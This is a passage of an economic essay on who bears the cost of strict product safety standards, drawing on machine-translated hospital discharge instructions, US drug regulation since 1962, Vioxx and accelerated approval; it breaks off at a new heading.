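# Who pays when safety standards for useful AI are strict: evidence from drugs, medical devices and driverless cars

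## What a stricter safety standard costs, and who pays

Governments require producers of medicines, medical devices, vehicles and some software to show that their products are safe. A product's assurance standard is the evidence of safety, and sometimes of benefit, that its producer must provide before or while people use it. A stricter standard keeps a larger number of harmful products away from the public, but it also delays good products, raises their prices and leads companies not to offer some of them. Economists have debated this trade-off for more than fifty years, mostly for drugs and mostly by adding up the effects across a whole country. These totals are a poor guide to who bears the burden, because people differ widely in what they would do without the product.

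American hospitals give families a sheet of discharge instructions when a child goes home. Some 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", and software can translate the sheet for them in seconds. But a federal regulation, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical. Discharge instructions fit that description on any ordinary reading. Human translation of such documents commonly takes several days, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), and by then the family is at home.

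The software does make mistakes. Martos and colleagues divided 34 instructions issued by Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections and compared professional translations with those of Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. The translators who scored the results did not know which translations came from the software. In Spanish, 7% of sections contained an error that could affect care, both for the professionals and for the software. In Somali, the figure was 13% for the professionals and 92% for the software. One error in the study changed "feeding tube" to "test tube" in a line telling parents to check the tube's position before each feed.

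For most of these families, though, machine translation should be compared with no translation, not with professional translation. Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, examined 200 discharge records from a New England hospital that serves many patients who speak little English. All 100 patients who preferred English got instructions in English. Of the 100 who preferred another language, 8 got instructions in it. None of the 20 who spoke less common languages, including Somali, did. *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, found a higher rate of 55%, against 99% for English speakers. The New England records run from 2017 to 2022, before the current rule on machine translation, so the rule did not create the gap, but it does affect whether cheap software can close it.

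A person's actual alternative is what they would use or do if the product were not available, and it may be nothing. Here it is often an English sheet plus whatever the parent remembers of a spoken explanation. An underserved group is one whose members have a much worse actual alternative than most people because of their income, where they live, a disability, their age or a rare condition.

The health department's Office for Civil Rights, which wrote the rule, explained it in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Insurers and other providers had told the office that machine translation could cut costs. The office replied that the technology "still carries significant potential for error", and that the rule balanced convenience against the critical nature of communication in health care. It allowed for urgency by letting an ambulance crew with no other help translate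 by machine first, provided a human checks the translation as soon as practicable. But calling the benefit of machine translation "convenience" assumes that the family would otherwise get the free, accurate and timely translation that the regulation promises, rather than a page they cannot read.

### Two ways to be wrong

Some standards, like the translation rule, apply each time somebody uses the product. Others work through premarket review, in which a regulator checks the evidence before anyone may sell or use the product, or through post-market monitoring, which collects evidence of harm and benefit once the product is in use. Under any of these, a regulator with incomplete evidence can make a false approval, which allows a product that does more harm than good, or a false rejection, which blocks or delays a product that does more good than harm.

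Statisticians call the two kinds of mistake type I and type II errors. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) defines a type I error in a clinical trial as declaring a positive result when the truth is negative, and a type II error as the reverse. The numbers are easy to mix up. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1979 to 1994, uses "type 1" for approving a harmful drug, while the columnist Walter Williams, in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (2018), uses it for rejecting a good one.

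The victims of a false rejection are harder to identify. If an approved drug injures a child, the parents know the drug's name, reporters can visit the hospital, and the company and the regulator have to answer for the injury. But the parents of a child who dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured have probably never heard of the drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on a website critical of the agency, adds that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected, because injuries lead to complaints and then to a review. No similar process leads the regulator to reconsider a drug it wrongly rejected.

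Miller's own example is human insulin made with gene-splicing. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approval after four months of review, when the average was more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were good but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller got the signature from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on vacation. Williams quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

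These writers all oppose the FDA's caution, and they offer evidence about incentives but not about how many good drugs the agency delayed, or by how much. The incentive weakens when patients organize. Miller concedes that AIDS groups forced the agency to speed up approvals, and he complains that patients with less skilled advocates got less. That is a worry for underserved groups, which are often small and scattered.

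False approvals can also harm people without anyone recognizing the cause. In the Seattle study, one translation error dropped the line telling a sick patient to take rescue medication. A parent who cannot read the English original cannot tell that a line is missing, and if the child gets worse, nobody may ever connect it with the translation.

How much weight each mistake deserves depends on how much harm it does. Grieve notes that trial designers customarily accept a 5% chance of a type I error (concluding that an ineffective drug works) and a 10% or 20% chance of a type II error (failing to detect that an effective drug works). He calls these limits arbitrary because they ignore the relative harm of the two errors. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that society typically loses more from keeping an effective drug off the market than from letting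 an ineffective one on. This comparison does not cover drugs that injure people.

### Waiting, fixed costs and per-use costs

The most obvious drawback of a safety standard is delay. Approval lag is how much later a product reaches people than it would have under a lighter standard or in another country. It can be very expensive when the product is important and everyone needs it at once. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though regulators had sped up the process.

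A second cost is the fixed cost of compliance, which is the same however many people use the product. To test the translation software in Seattle, the researchers needed professional translations of every section and two more translators per language to score the translations. This takes as much work for Somali as for Spanish but benefits far fewer families. Developers also face work that does not shrink with the number of users. The hospital had 1,917 professionally translated documents for adapting the software to Spanish and 216 for Chinese. The vendor had not enabled adaptation for Somali.

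Finally, some compliance costs recur with every use, such as the fee of a translator who checks each sheet or the wage of a person who monitors a machine. A company or hospital can absorb these costs and earn less on each use, or pass them on in the price. US hospitals are not allowed to charge patients for translation, so they probably translate fewer documents instead. In an ordinary market, the price rises and the poorest customers are the first to stop buying.

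People with money can sometimes avoid the effects of a strict standard by travelling to a country that has already approved a drug or by paying for a human expert. How much the standard harms people who can do neither depends on how long they have to wait and how good their actual alternative is.

### What one group gains from an extra test

Suppose a regulator is thinking of adding one more test before launch. To keep things simple, assume that the test catches every bad product and passes every good one. For a given group of users, the expected gain per person is

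q·h·D − (1−q)·b·T

where

- q is the chance that the product is bad,
- h is the yearly harm that a bad product does to each user,
- D is the number of years before anyone would notice the harm,
- b is the yearly benefit of a good product over the group's actual alternative,
- T is the delay in years.

The first term is the harm that the test prevents. With probability q the product is bad, and without the test each user would suffer harm h a year for D years before somebody pulled it from the market. The second term is the benefit that users lose while they wait for a good product. h and b can be in any unit, such as dollars or days of good health, as long as it is the same for both. Strictly, h should also be measured relative to what the product replaces, which may itself be unreliable.

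Suppose q = 0.1, h = 8, D = 2 and T = 1. The test then prevents an expected harm of 1.6 per user (0.1 × 8 × 2). A group with a decent alternative (b = 1) loses 0.9 by waiting (0.9 × 1 × 1), so the test leaves it 0.7 better off. A group with almost nothing to fall back on (b = 5) loses 4.5, so the same test of the same product leaves it 2.9 worse off.

| Group | Harm prevented | Benefit lost by waiting | Gain per user |
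|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternative (b = 1, h = 8) | 1.6 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Poor alternative (b = 5, h = 8) | 1.6 | 4.5 | −2.9 |
| Poor alternative, product works worse for them (b = 5, h = 30) | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The last row changes only the harm to the second group. If the product works worse for them, so that a bad version does each of them 30 units of harm a year, the test prevents 6.0 units and their net gain is 1.5. They then gain more from the strict standard than the comfortable group does. They break even at h = 22.5. If h is 8 again, they come out ahead only if the test takes less than about 4.3 months.

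This may not show up in an average over everyone. If nine users in ten belong to the first group and one in ten to the second (with h = 8 for both), the average gain is 0.34 per user. A regulator who looks only at that figure will add the test, even though it leaves a tenth of the users worse off. One possible correction is a distributional weight, a number that makes a dollar of gain or loss count for more when it falls on a poorer person.

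Much of the dispute over strict standards is about the size of b and h for the worst-off people, and the two often rise together. Somali-speaking families seem to have both the worst alternative and the worst software. The translation studies cannot establish which effect is larger. Martos and colleagues compared the software with professional translators but did not measure what happened to patients, or whether a family does better with a faulty Somali sheet than with a correct English one. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites evidence that any language assistance improves understanding compared with ad hoc efforts, though a sheet with errors in nine sections out of ten might be an exception.

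The numbers also go out of date as software improves. The Seattle hospital had picked an older type of translation software over a large language model, partly because its staff feared that the language model would invent things. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked four sets of instructions translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. They found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's versions, but some in those of Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. In a larger test, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions by a Large Language Model* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), physicians and interpreters judged 100 sets of instructions that Claude Sonnet had translated into Spanish and found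 them accurate. Better software lowers both q and h, which weakens the case for checking every page. But neither study tested Somali, and *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* describes substantially higher error rates for indigenous, refugee and regional languages. A single rule for all languages is therefore likely to be too strict for some patients or too lax for others.

Mulligan argues that a cost-benefit analysis of the FDA is incomplete unless it counts what people take in the meantime, including unsafe and ineffective remedies outside the agency's jurisdiction. Treating "no approved product" as "no treatment" is another common mistake, because it sets the value of the alternative at zero. When the alternative does harm, b is larger than the product's own benefit.

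### When the product never arrives

So far we have assumed that the good product always arrives after T years. It may never arrive for a small group, because a company has to recover its fixed costs from the people who buy. If F is the fixed compliance cost and m is the margin on each user after the cost of serving them, the company needs at least F/m users to break even. With a fixed cost of $10 million and a margin of $20, it needs 500,000 users. A group of 50,000 would bring in only $1 million at that margin, so the company would not launch the product for them unless it could earn at least $200 on each user.

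These are round numbers for illustration (researchers have estimated real ones for medical devices). In practice, it matters a great deal whether one set of evidence covers everybody. If it does, the 50,000 can share the fixed cost with a larger market. If the regulator wants separate evidence for each language, age group or rare condition, each group has to bear its own fixed cost. That is awkward, because separate evidence is what would reveal that a product works worse for one of these groups.

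Per-user costs raise the threshold. If the company must also pay $10 per user for a human check and cannot raise its price, its margin falls to $10 per user, so it needs a million users.

Not launching is far worse for users than a delay. If the product would have stayed useful for ten years, the group with b = 5 loses an expected 0.9 × 5 × 10 = 45 per user, compared with 4.5 for a one-year wait. No plausible value of h in the example makes up for that. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its system. In the model, moderate safety rules can leave the market better off, while overly strict ones may drive the provider out. The model also allows for a subsidy that lowers the cost of safety investment. In the launch example, if a public body paid $9 million of the $10 million, the threshold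 would fall to 50,000 users with the standard unchanged.

### What the formula leaves out

Real tests are imperfect. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) describes a standard case, in which a trial wrongly passes 5% of treatments that do not work and wrongly fails 20% of those that do. If one treatment in five works, 20% of the positive results are false; if one in ten works, 36% are. The formula for the group with b = 1 can include these error rates, on the assumption that a company abandons a product that fails, at a loss of five years of use. The test then catches 95% of the bad products, which prevents 1.52 units of harm, but 1.62 units are lost to delay and wrongful rejection. The result is a net loss of 0.1, compared with a net gain of 0.7 when the test is perfect.

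A stricter standard could also increase use by building trust. People who would have refused an unchecked product may accept one that has passed a demanding test, and a scandal can scare people away from good products along with bad ones. The size of this effect probably varies a lot between products. Trust may not match quality, either. According to *Beyond translation*, patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about the errors.

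The formula also treats D as fixed, but D depends on how good the monitoring is. If post-market monitoring cut D from two years to six months, the first group in the example would go from gaining 0.7 to losing 0.5, and a regulator could reasonably allow the product onto the market and monitor it. Monitoring helps small groups less, because a rare injury takes longer to show up among 50,000 users than among five million, and longer still if those users seldom see a doctor who would report it.

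Developers and regulators learn things from a technology's use that they don't learn from testing. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, list the regulator's basic options as restrictions in advance, withdrawal afterwards and liability for harm, and they favor restrictions in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They give nuclear power as a cautionary example. From 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on a design that even contemporaries did not think the most promising for safety or efficiency. On the other side, they describe an argument by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that when harms are irreversible and likely to appear in many sectors together, a planner may want to keep a technology out of high-risk sectors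 until its use in safer ones has shown that the harms are unlikely. Under either approach somebody has to use the technology first, and the formula does not count what everyone else learns from them.

The calculation also leaves out people who never chose the product. A driverless car can hit a pedestrian, and a mistranslated warning about an infection can affect a whole household. If a bad product does e units of yearly harm to outsiders for each user, the test is worth a further q·e·D. In the example, if e is above 14.5, this benefit outweighs the 2.9 lost by the group with the poor alternative, though that group still bears the loss. Delay can also harm outsiders, as with a vaccine that slows the spread of a disease. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison for releasing AI models that anyone can download, weighing the yearly loss from delay against the harm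 from misuse. In the most extreme case, a product's failure could ruin everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) separates that case from ordinary product testing, where the worst outcome of a test is a delay or a lost investment. If e is large enough, differences in b between groups of users no longer affect the decision.

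## US drug approval since 1962: the measured cost of waiting

Most of what economists know about approval lag comes from American drug regulation. In 1962 Congress sharply tightened the assurance standard for drugs. Britain, which had comparable medicine and its own drug industry, kept a looser standard, so researchers could compare which drugs were available to patients in each country.

### What the 1962 law added

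A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them start selling it unless the agency objected within 60 days. According to the political scientist David Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), companies did not have to show that a drug worked, and they could give doctors unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

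Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the US market because it had not been adequately tested. But 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 of their patients took the drug, at least 624 of them while pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who got it from American sources. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

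Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Since then a company has needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and must follow rules on running the tests and obtaining consent. It must also provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug does what the company claims. The evidence requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and had already been kept off the market under the old law. Congress meant it to stop people from wasting money on useless drugs, or taking them when a good drug would have cured them.

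Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages of paperwork for a new product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968. According to Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development time rose from a couple of years to most of a decade.

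### The gap with Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, counted the new drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He reported in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. When a drug reached both countries at different times, Britain got it first about twice as often as the United States. The US lag was worst for drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system, and for diuretics and antibacterials.

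This count can't show whether the extra British drugs would have helped American patients, so Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and concluded that they generally belonged on the American market. He also surveyed doctors and found that the British ones considered the drugs important, while most of the Americans had never heard of them.

At the end of the decade, the United States still lagged other countries in approving drugs. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (Wardell, 1979) lists it as the 51st country to approve rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the 106th to approve co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973. The agency also held up research. In 1969 the company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevents second heart attacks, but an FDA reviewer demanded so much additional data that Squibb gave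 up. Five years later the government began a $16 million trial of the same question.

Wardell's most striking estimate was that practolol, a beta blocker (a class of drugs that slow the heart), would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors had it and used it optimally on heart attack patients. Optimal use is a lot to expect of doctors. Defenders of the FDA also liked to cite practolol as a drug the country was lucky to have avoided. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims from its use in Britain, 100 of them severe. Wardell knew about the toxicity but thought heart patients would accept it for a better chance of survival.

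At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that Americans were not deprived of any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. For beta blockers, they could point to propranolol, which the agency had approved in 1968. But doctors could not safely give propranolol to some patients with asthma or heart failure, and practolol had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs. The FDA's answer was reasonable for the average heart patient but wrong for these patients, whose alternative to practolol was much worse.

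Timolol, a later beta blocker, allows a cleaner estimate of how many deaths a delay can cause. The FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after researchers published a trial showing that it worked. The agency's own figures implied that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Gieringer attributes roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the delay. He concedes that doctors could prescribe propranolol for the same purpose in the meantime. Few were likely to do so without FDA approval for that use, but any who did reduced the number of deaths attributable to the delay.

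Gieringer also tried to measure the harm from delay across all drugs. He estimated how much new drugs had reduced American death rates between 1950 and 1977, mostly by treating high blood pressure and so preventing strokes. If every one of those gains had come a year later, he calculated, there would have been 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths per decade. He compared this with the worst drug disasters abroad, which the United States had largely escaped: thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and an antidiarrheal drug that injured some 11,000 people in Japan. He estimated that any of the three might have caused up to 10,000 casualties in the United States.

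That comparison makes caution look very harmful, but it assumes that a drug's benefits begin when the FDA approves it. Gieringer notes that doctors neglected blood pressure drugs for more than a decade after the FDA approved the first ones, until a public education campaign in the early 1970s. A year's delay at the FDA would have mattered much less than a year's delay in the campaign. He also doubts that longer testing would have prevented the disasters, noting that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal what thalidomide does to a fetus.

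By the 1980s, Britain's lead in exclusive drugs had shrunk. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, counts 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States. Britain still got 114 drugs first, against 41 for the United States. The delay varied by disease. Drugs for the lungs reached Britain 5.1 years sooner and cancer drugs 2.9 years sooner, but drugs for infections only 0.8 years sooner.

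### Peltzman's sum

In 1973, the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman published the first full cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 law. He used doctors' behavior as evidence instead of judging the drugs himself. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for a typical new drug should have fallen over its first few years, as doctors found out. Peltzman estimated demand curves for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs, so the law could not save much. He estimated the saving at about $100 million a year.

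Against the benefits of the 1962 rules, Peltzman weighed the loss of drugs that never reached the market. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the number of new chemical entities (drugs based on a molecule not sold before) fell to 16 a year, compared with the 41 expected from earlier trends. Peltzman valued the loss of these drugs, and of the information that companies could no longer put in their advertising, at $300 million to $400 million a year. Existing drugs also cost patients about $50 million more because they faced less competition. After subtracting the benefits, he put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5% to 10% on every prescription.

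Peltzman's critics doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and in other countries too. Gieringer adds that the public wanted safer drugs after thalidomide, so companies might have become more careful without a new law. Peltzman had anticipated the first objection. His model predicted the number of new drugs from market growth, and the relationship between the two changed when the law took effect. The drop was also large compared with Britain, at 54%. These are decent answers, but they do not rule out a change in what American companies and patients wanted at about the same time.

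FDA officials disputed Peltzman's conclusion. They told the Senate that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the law must have kept out mainly trivial ones. Peltzman answered that the agency's judgments of importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a significant drop. Senator Gaylord Nelson told him that his study was "totally useless" if he could not name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman was not a pharmacologist, and even a pharmacologist could not have named drugs that companies never developed.

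A more serious problem is that Peltzman measured a drug's value by how much of it people bought. As Seidman explains, a doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and gets much of his information from the manufacturer. Few doctors see enough similar patients to tell from experience whether a drug works. If Seidman is right, sales of a useless drug could stay steady for years, and Peltzman's test would not detect the waste. Nineteenth-century Americans, for example, bought huge quantities of worthless patent medicines.

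His measure is also a poor guide to how underserved groups fared. A patient who cannot afford a new drug adds nothing to the demand for it, so the calculation leaves out that patient's loss. This could bias the result in either direction, since poor patients may have lost useful drugs or been spared useless ones they could barely afford.

### User fees and Vioxx

In the late 1970s the FDA took an average of 34 months to approve an application, although the law allowed it six. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees to the FDA, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines for its decisions, generally six to ten months. The fees paid for more reviewers. The act did not change what companies had to prove, so it comes close to an experiment in reducing the delay while holding the standard fixed.

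Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) estimates that they would have fallen to 20.4 months on earlier trends, so user fees account for about six of the ten months. Most of the improvement came in the first five years.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, then put a value on those months. They used sales data to estimate that patients and companies gained a total of $14 billion to $31 billion from having the drugs sooner, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later had to withdraw for safety reasons. They assumed that the fees caused all of these withdrawals and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.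 Even so, they found a loss of at most 56,000 years of life, so the faster reviews seemed clearly worthwhile.

One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold to arthritis patients from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it. They took the number from a database of reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has done harm. But a heart attack in an elderly arthritis patient does not look suspicious, so few doctors would think to report the painkiller. The FDA warns against using the database to work out how often a drug causes harm.

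Epidemiologists reached a very different estimate, that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease. They took the increases in risk from two of Merck's trials (a fivefold risk of heart attack at high doses and a doubled risk at standard doses) and applied them to the 107 million Vioxx prescriptions filled by American pharmacies. About 44% of such cases are fatal, which implies 38,720 to 61,600 deaths. A 2024 recalculation included these deaths in the user-fee calculation, valuing each lost year of life at $100,000 to $300,000, and this changed the gain to a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. Both ends of that range use the highest estimate of the benefits, $31 billion.

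The higher death toll is uncertain too, and an FDA official dismissed it as the product of a mathematical model. The same epidemiologists had studied 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan, who took painkillers of this kind. Among them, Vioxx raised the risk of serious heart disease by a factor of about 3 at high doses and 1.23 at standard doses, though the increase at standard doses could be due to chance. Using these ratios instead of those from Merck's trials lowers the estimated national toll by almost two-thirds.

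| Source of the Vioxx risk | Deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to the FDA | 1,349 | 22,000 |
| Kaiser Permanente patients | 14,000–22,000 | 220,000–350,000 |
| Merck's trials | 39,000–62,000 | 630,000–1,000,000 |

(All three rows assume that each death cost 16.2 years of life, and the last two that 44% of cases were fatal.)

Faster review saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. That gain is far larger than the loss in the first row, roughly equal to it in the second and far smaller in the third. The comparison depends on a single drug and on how risky its standard dose was.

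The result also depends on how much of the harm from Vioxx was due to user fees. If a slower review would have uncovered the danger, all of it was. But if the FDA would have approved Vioxx anyway, six months later, and Merck would have withdrawn it on the same date, a slower review would have prevented only about a tenth of the deaths. The harm would then no longer outweigh the benefits, even in the worst row of the table. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth. The fault may lie mainly with post-market monitoring, since about five years passed before the drug was withdrawn.

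A single drug can determine whether the benefits of faster approval outweigh the harms, because the two are distributed so differently. Getting a good drug six months sooner is worth at most six months of its benefits, and the total builds up gradually over dozens of drugs. A bad drug can cause harm for years, and the harm grows with the number of users. If millions of people take a drug that modestly increases a common risk, it can do more damage than all the other mistakes combined. If a disaster of this size happens once every twenty years on average, a seven-year study has about a 30% chance of including one. Most studies will then find that the benefits of fast approval far exceed the harms, and a few will find the opposite. Estimates of the harm from delay also depend heavily on a few exceptional drugs, such as the beta blockers.

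### What people turn to while they wait

Mulligan uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show why a cost-benefit analysis should count unregulated substitutes. Schools closed, and 20% of American adults skipped or postponed medical care for serious problems to avoid infection. Nobody had to show that these measures were safe or effective. Before the FDA had approved enough tests, businesses checked for fevers with thermometers, a much worse way to find infected people.

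Mulligan's estimate of the cost of a six-month vaccine delay depends mostly on such substitutes. Deaths alone account for $0.47 trillion. Adding what people gave up to avoid the virus brings the total to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, depending on how much sooner he assumes normal life would have resumed. The school closures are a weak part of the argument. American schools closed in the same week that the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine, so no approval system could have prevented the closures. A faster one might have ended them sooner, since many districts waited for their teachers to be vaccinated.

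Mulligan has better evidence from opioids. In 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, a change the FDA had pursued to prevent abuse. Several studies concluded that many users switched to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl. Mulligan believes the additional deaths from fentanyl far exceeded any reduction in deaths from OxyContin, although he accepts that law enforcement and new technology also helped the illegal markets grow. The people affected were already dependent on the drug, so they were more likely to seek a substitute than someone who has never tried a product.

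The same thing can happen outside medicine. Mulligan cites 1981 research that found more accidental electrocutions in parts of the US where licensing rules had made electricians scarce, apparently because people did their own wiring. Such dangerous substitutes probably do the most harm to people who cannot afford the safe option.

### A different threshold for each disease

A regulator could also adjust the standard to the patients' situation. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out what this would mean for drug trials. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does not work, whether the drug treats baldness or pancreatic cancer. They looked instead for the threshold that does the least expected harm to patients:

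expected harm = p₀·α·C₁ + p₁·β·C₂

where

- p₀ and p₁ are the chances that the drug is useless or effective,
- α is the chance that the trial passes a useless drug,
- β is the chance that it fails an effective one,
- C₁ and C₂ are the harms done by these two mistakes.

For a trial of a given size, lowering the chance of approving a useless drug (α) raises the chance of rejecting an effective one (β), because a trial that is harder to pass rejects more drugs of both kinds. A conventional trial sets α at 2.5% and β at 20%. If half of all candidate drugs work and trial results follow a normal curve, this α minimizes the expected harm only if approving a useless drug is about 4.8 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. That ratio is plausible for a mild illness with good treatments, but much less plausible for someone who will die within months, for whom a useless drug with side effects is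 not much worse than no drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's full model also sets the size of the trial and counts the patients who get the inferior treatment during it. They used national data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harms. The best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, more than ten times the conventional one. It was 16.6% for liver cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so by this measure the FDA is too lenient on drugs for that disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later version of the analysis.

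This is probably the most useful idea in the literature for underserved groups, because it ties the standard to what patients stand to lose by waiting. But with a threshold of 27.9%, more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. If only one candidate in ten works, about seven in ten approved drugs would be useless, compared with two in ten under the conventional rule, although a success rate that low would be a reason for a stricter threshold. Dying patients and their families would have to choose among these drugs, and in the United States many would pay for them. The model includes harm to health but not the price of the drugs. It also assumes that a "bad" drug only fails to work and has side effects, so it does not account for a disaster like Vioxx.

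Severity is also averaged over everyone with the disease, but two people with the same heart condition can have very different treatment options if one of them cannot take propranolol.

The FDA has sometimes relaxed its rules case by case. It normally asked for two successful trials. In the 1970s, a trial with only fifty patients suggested that a drug called arabinoside-A cut the death rate for one type of brain infection from 70% to less than 30%. At those rates, giving half the patients in a second trial of that size a placebo would have led to about ten more deaths than giving them all the drug. Wardell recounts that the agency found a way to count the single trial as enough, though he thought it should not have had to work around its rules to do so.

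The FDA has since become more open to the statistical methods behind these proposals. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's 2026 draft guidance allows Bayesian designs, which can draw on evidence from outside the trial and may need fewer patients. Companies that use these designs have to do more work in advance to show that they are sound. Smaller trials would help most with rare diseases, where patients are hard to find, but the extra preparation adds a fixed compliance cost.

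### AIDS and accelerated approval

AIDS patients argued for a different standard before statisticians did. In the 1980s the disease killed nearly everyone who developed it, and there was no good treatment. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They also wanted trials to admit women, people of color and drug users, whom researchers had often left out. Joining a trial was sometimes the only way for a patient to get any treatment.

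The FDA made it easier for people who could not join a trial to get experimental drugs, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases. This lets a company start selling a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV this was a count of certain immune cells, and for cancer it is often tumor shrinkage. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit, so part of the evidence is gathered after launch instead of before. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that the FDA applies a different statistical threshold to drugs in its accelerated programs.

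Relying on surrogate measurements worked for HIV, because drugs that improved them also kept people alive. *Cost of Caution* (Sun and Philipson, 2010) estimates that getting the combination therapy that transformed AIDS care one year earlier would have been worth $19 billion to patients, or about $16,000 each. The manufacturer would have earned about $4 billion more. Sun and Philipson chose this therapy because it was a great success, so their estimate can't be applied to the average drug.

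Cancer drugs have a weaker record. Tumors often shrink without the patient living any longer, and researchers found that many cancer drugs given accelerated approval still lacked evidence years later that they lengthened or improved life. Some companies were slow to finish the required trials. They had little reason to hurry, since the drug was already on sale and a bad result could only hurt them. Even after a failed trial, the FDA could take years to remove a drug. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed on the market for more than three years after a large trial had found no benefit.

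In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report on the trial's progress about every six months. It also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails. These changes preserve early access and shorten the time patients spend taking a drug that does not work, which is D in the formula. They may also raise the fixed compliance cost before launch, which could delay a small company's drug for a rare disease.

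### Who bore the lag

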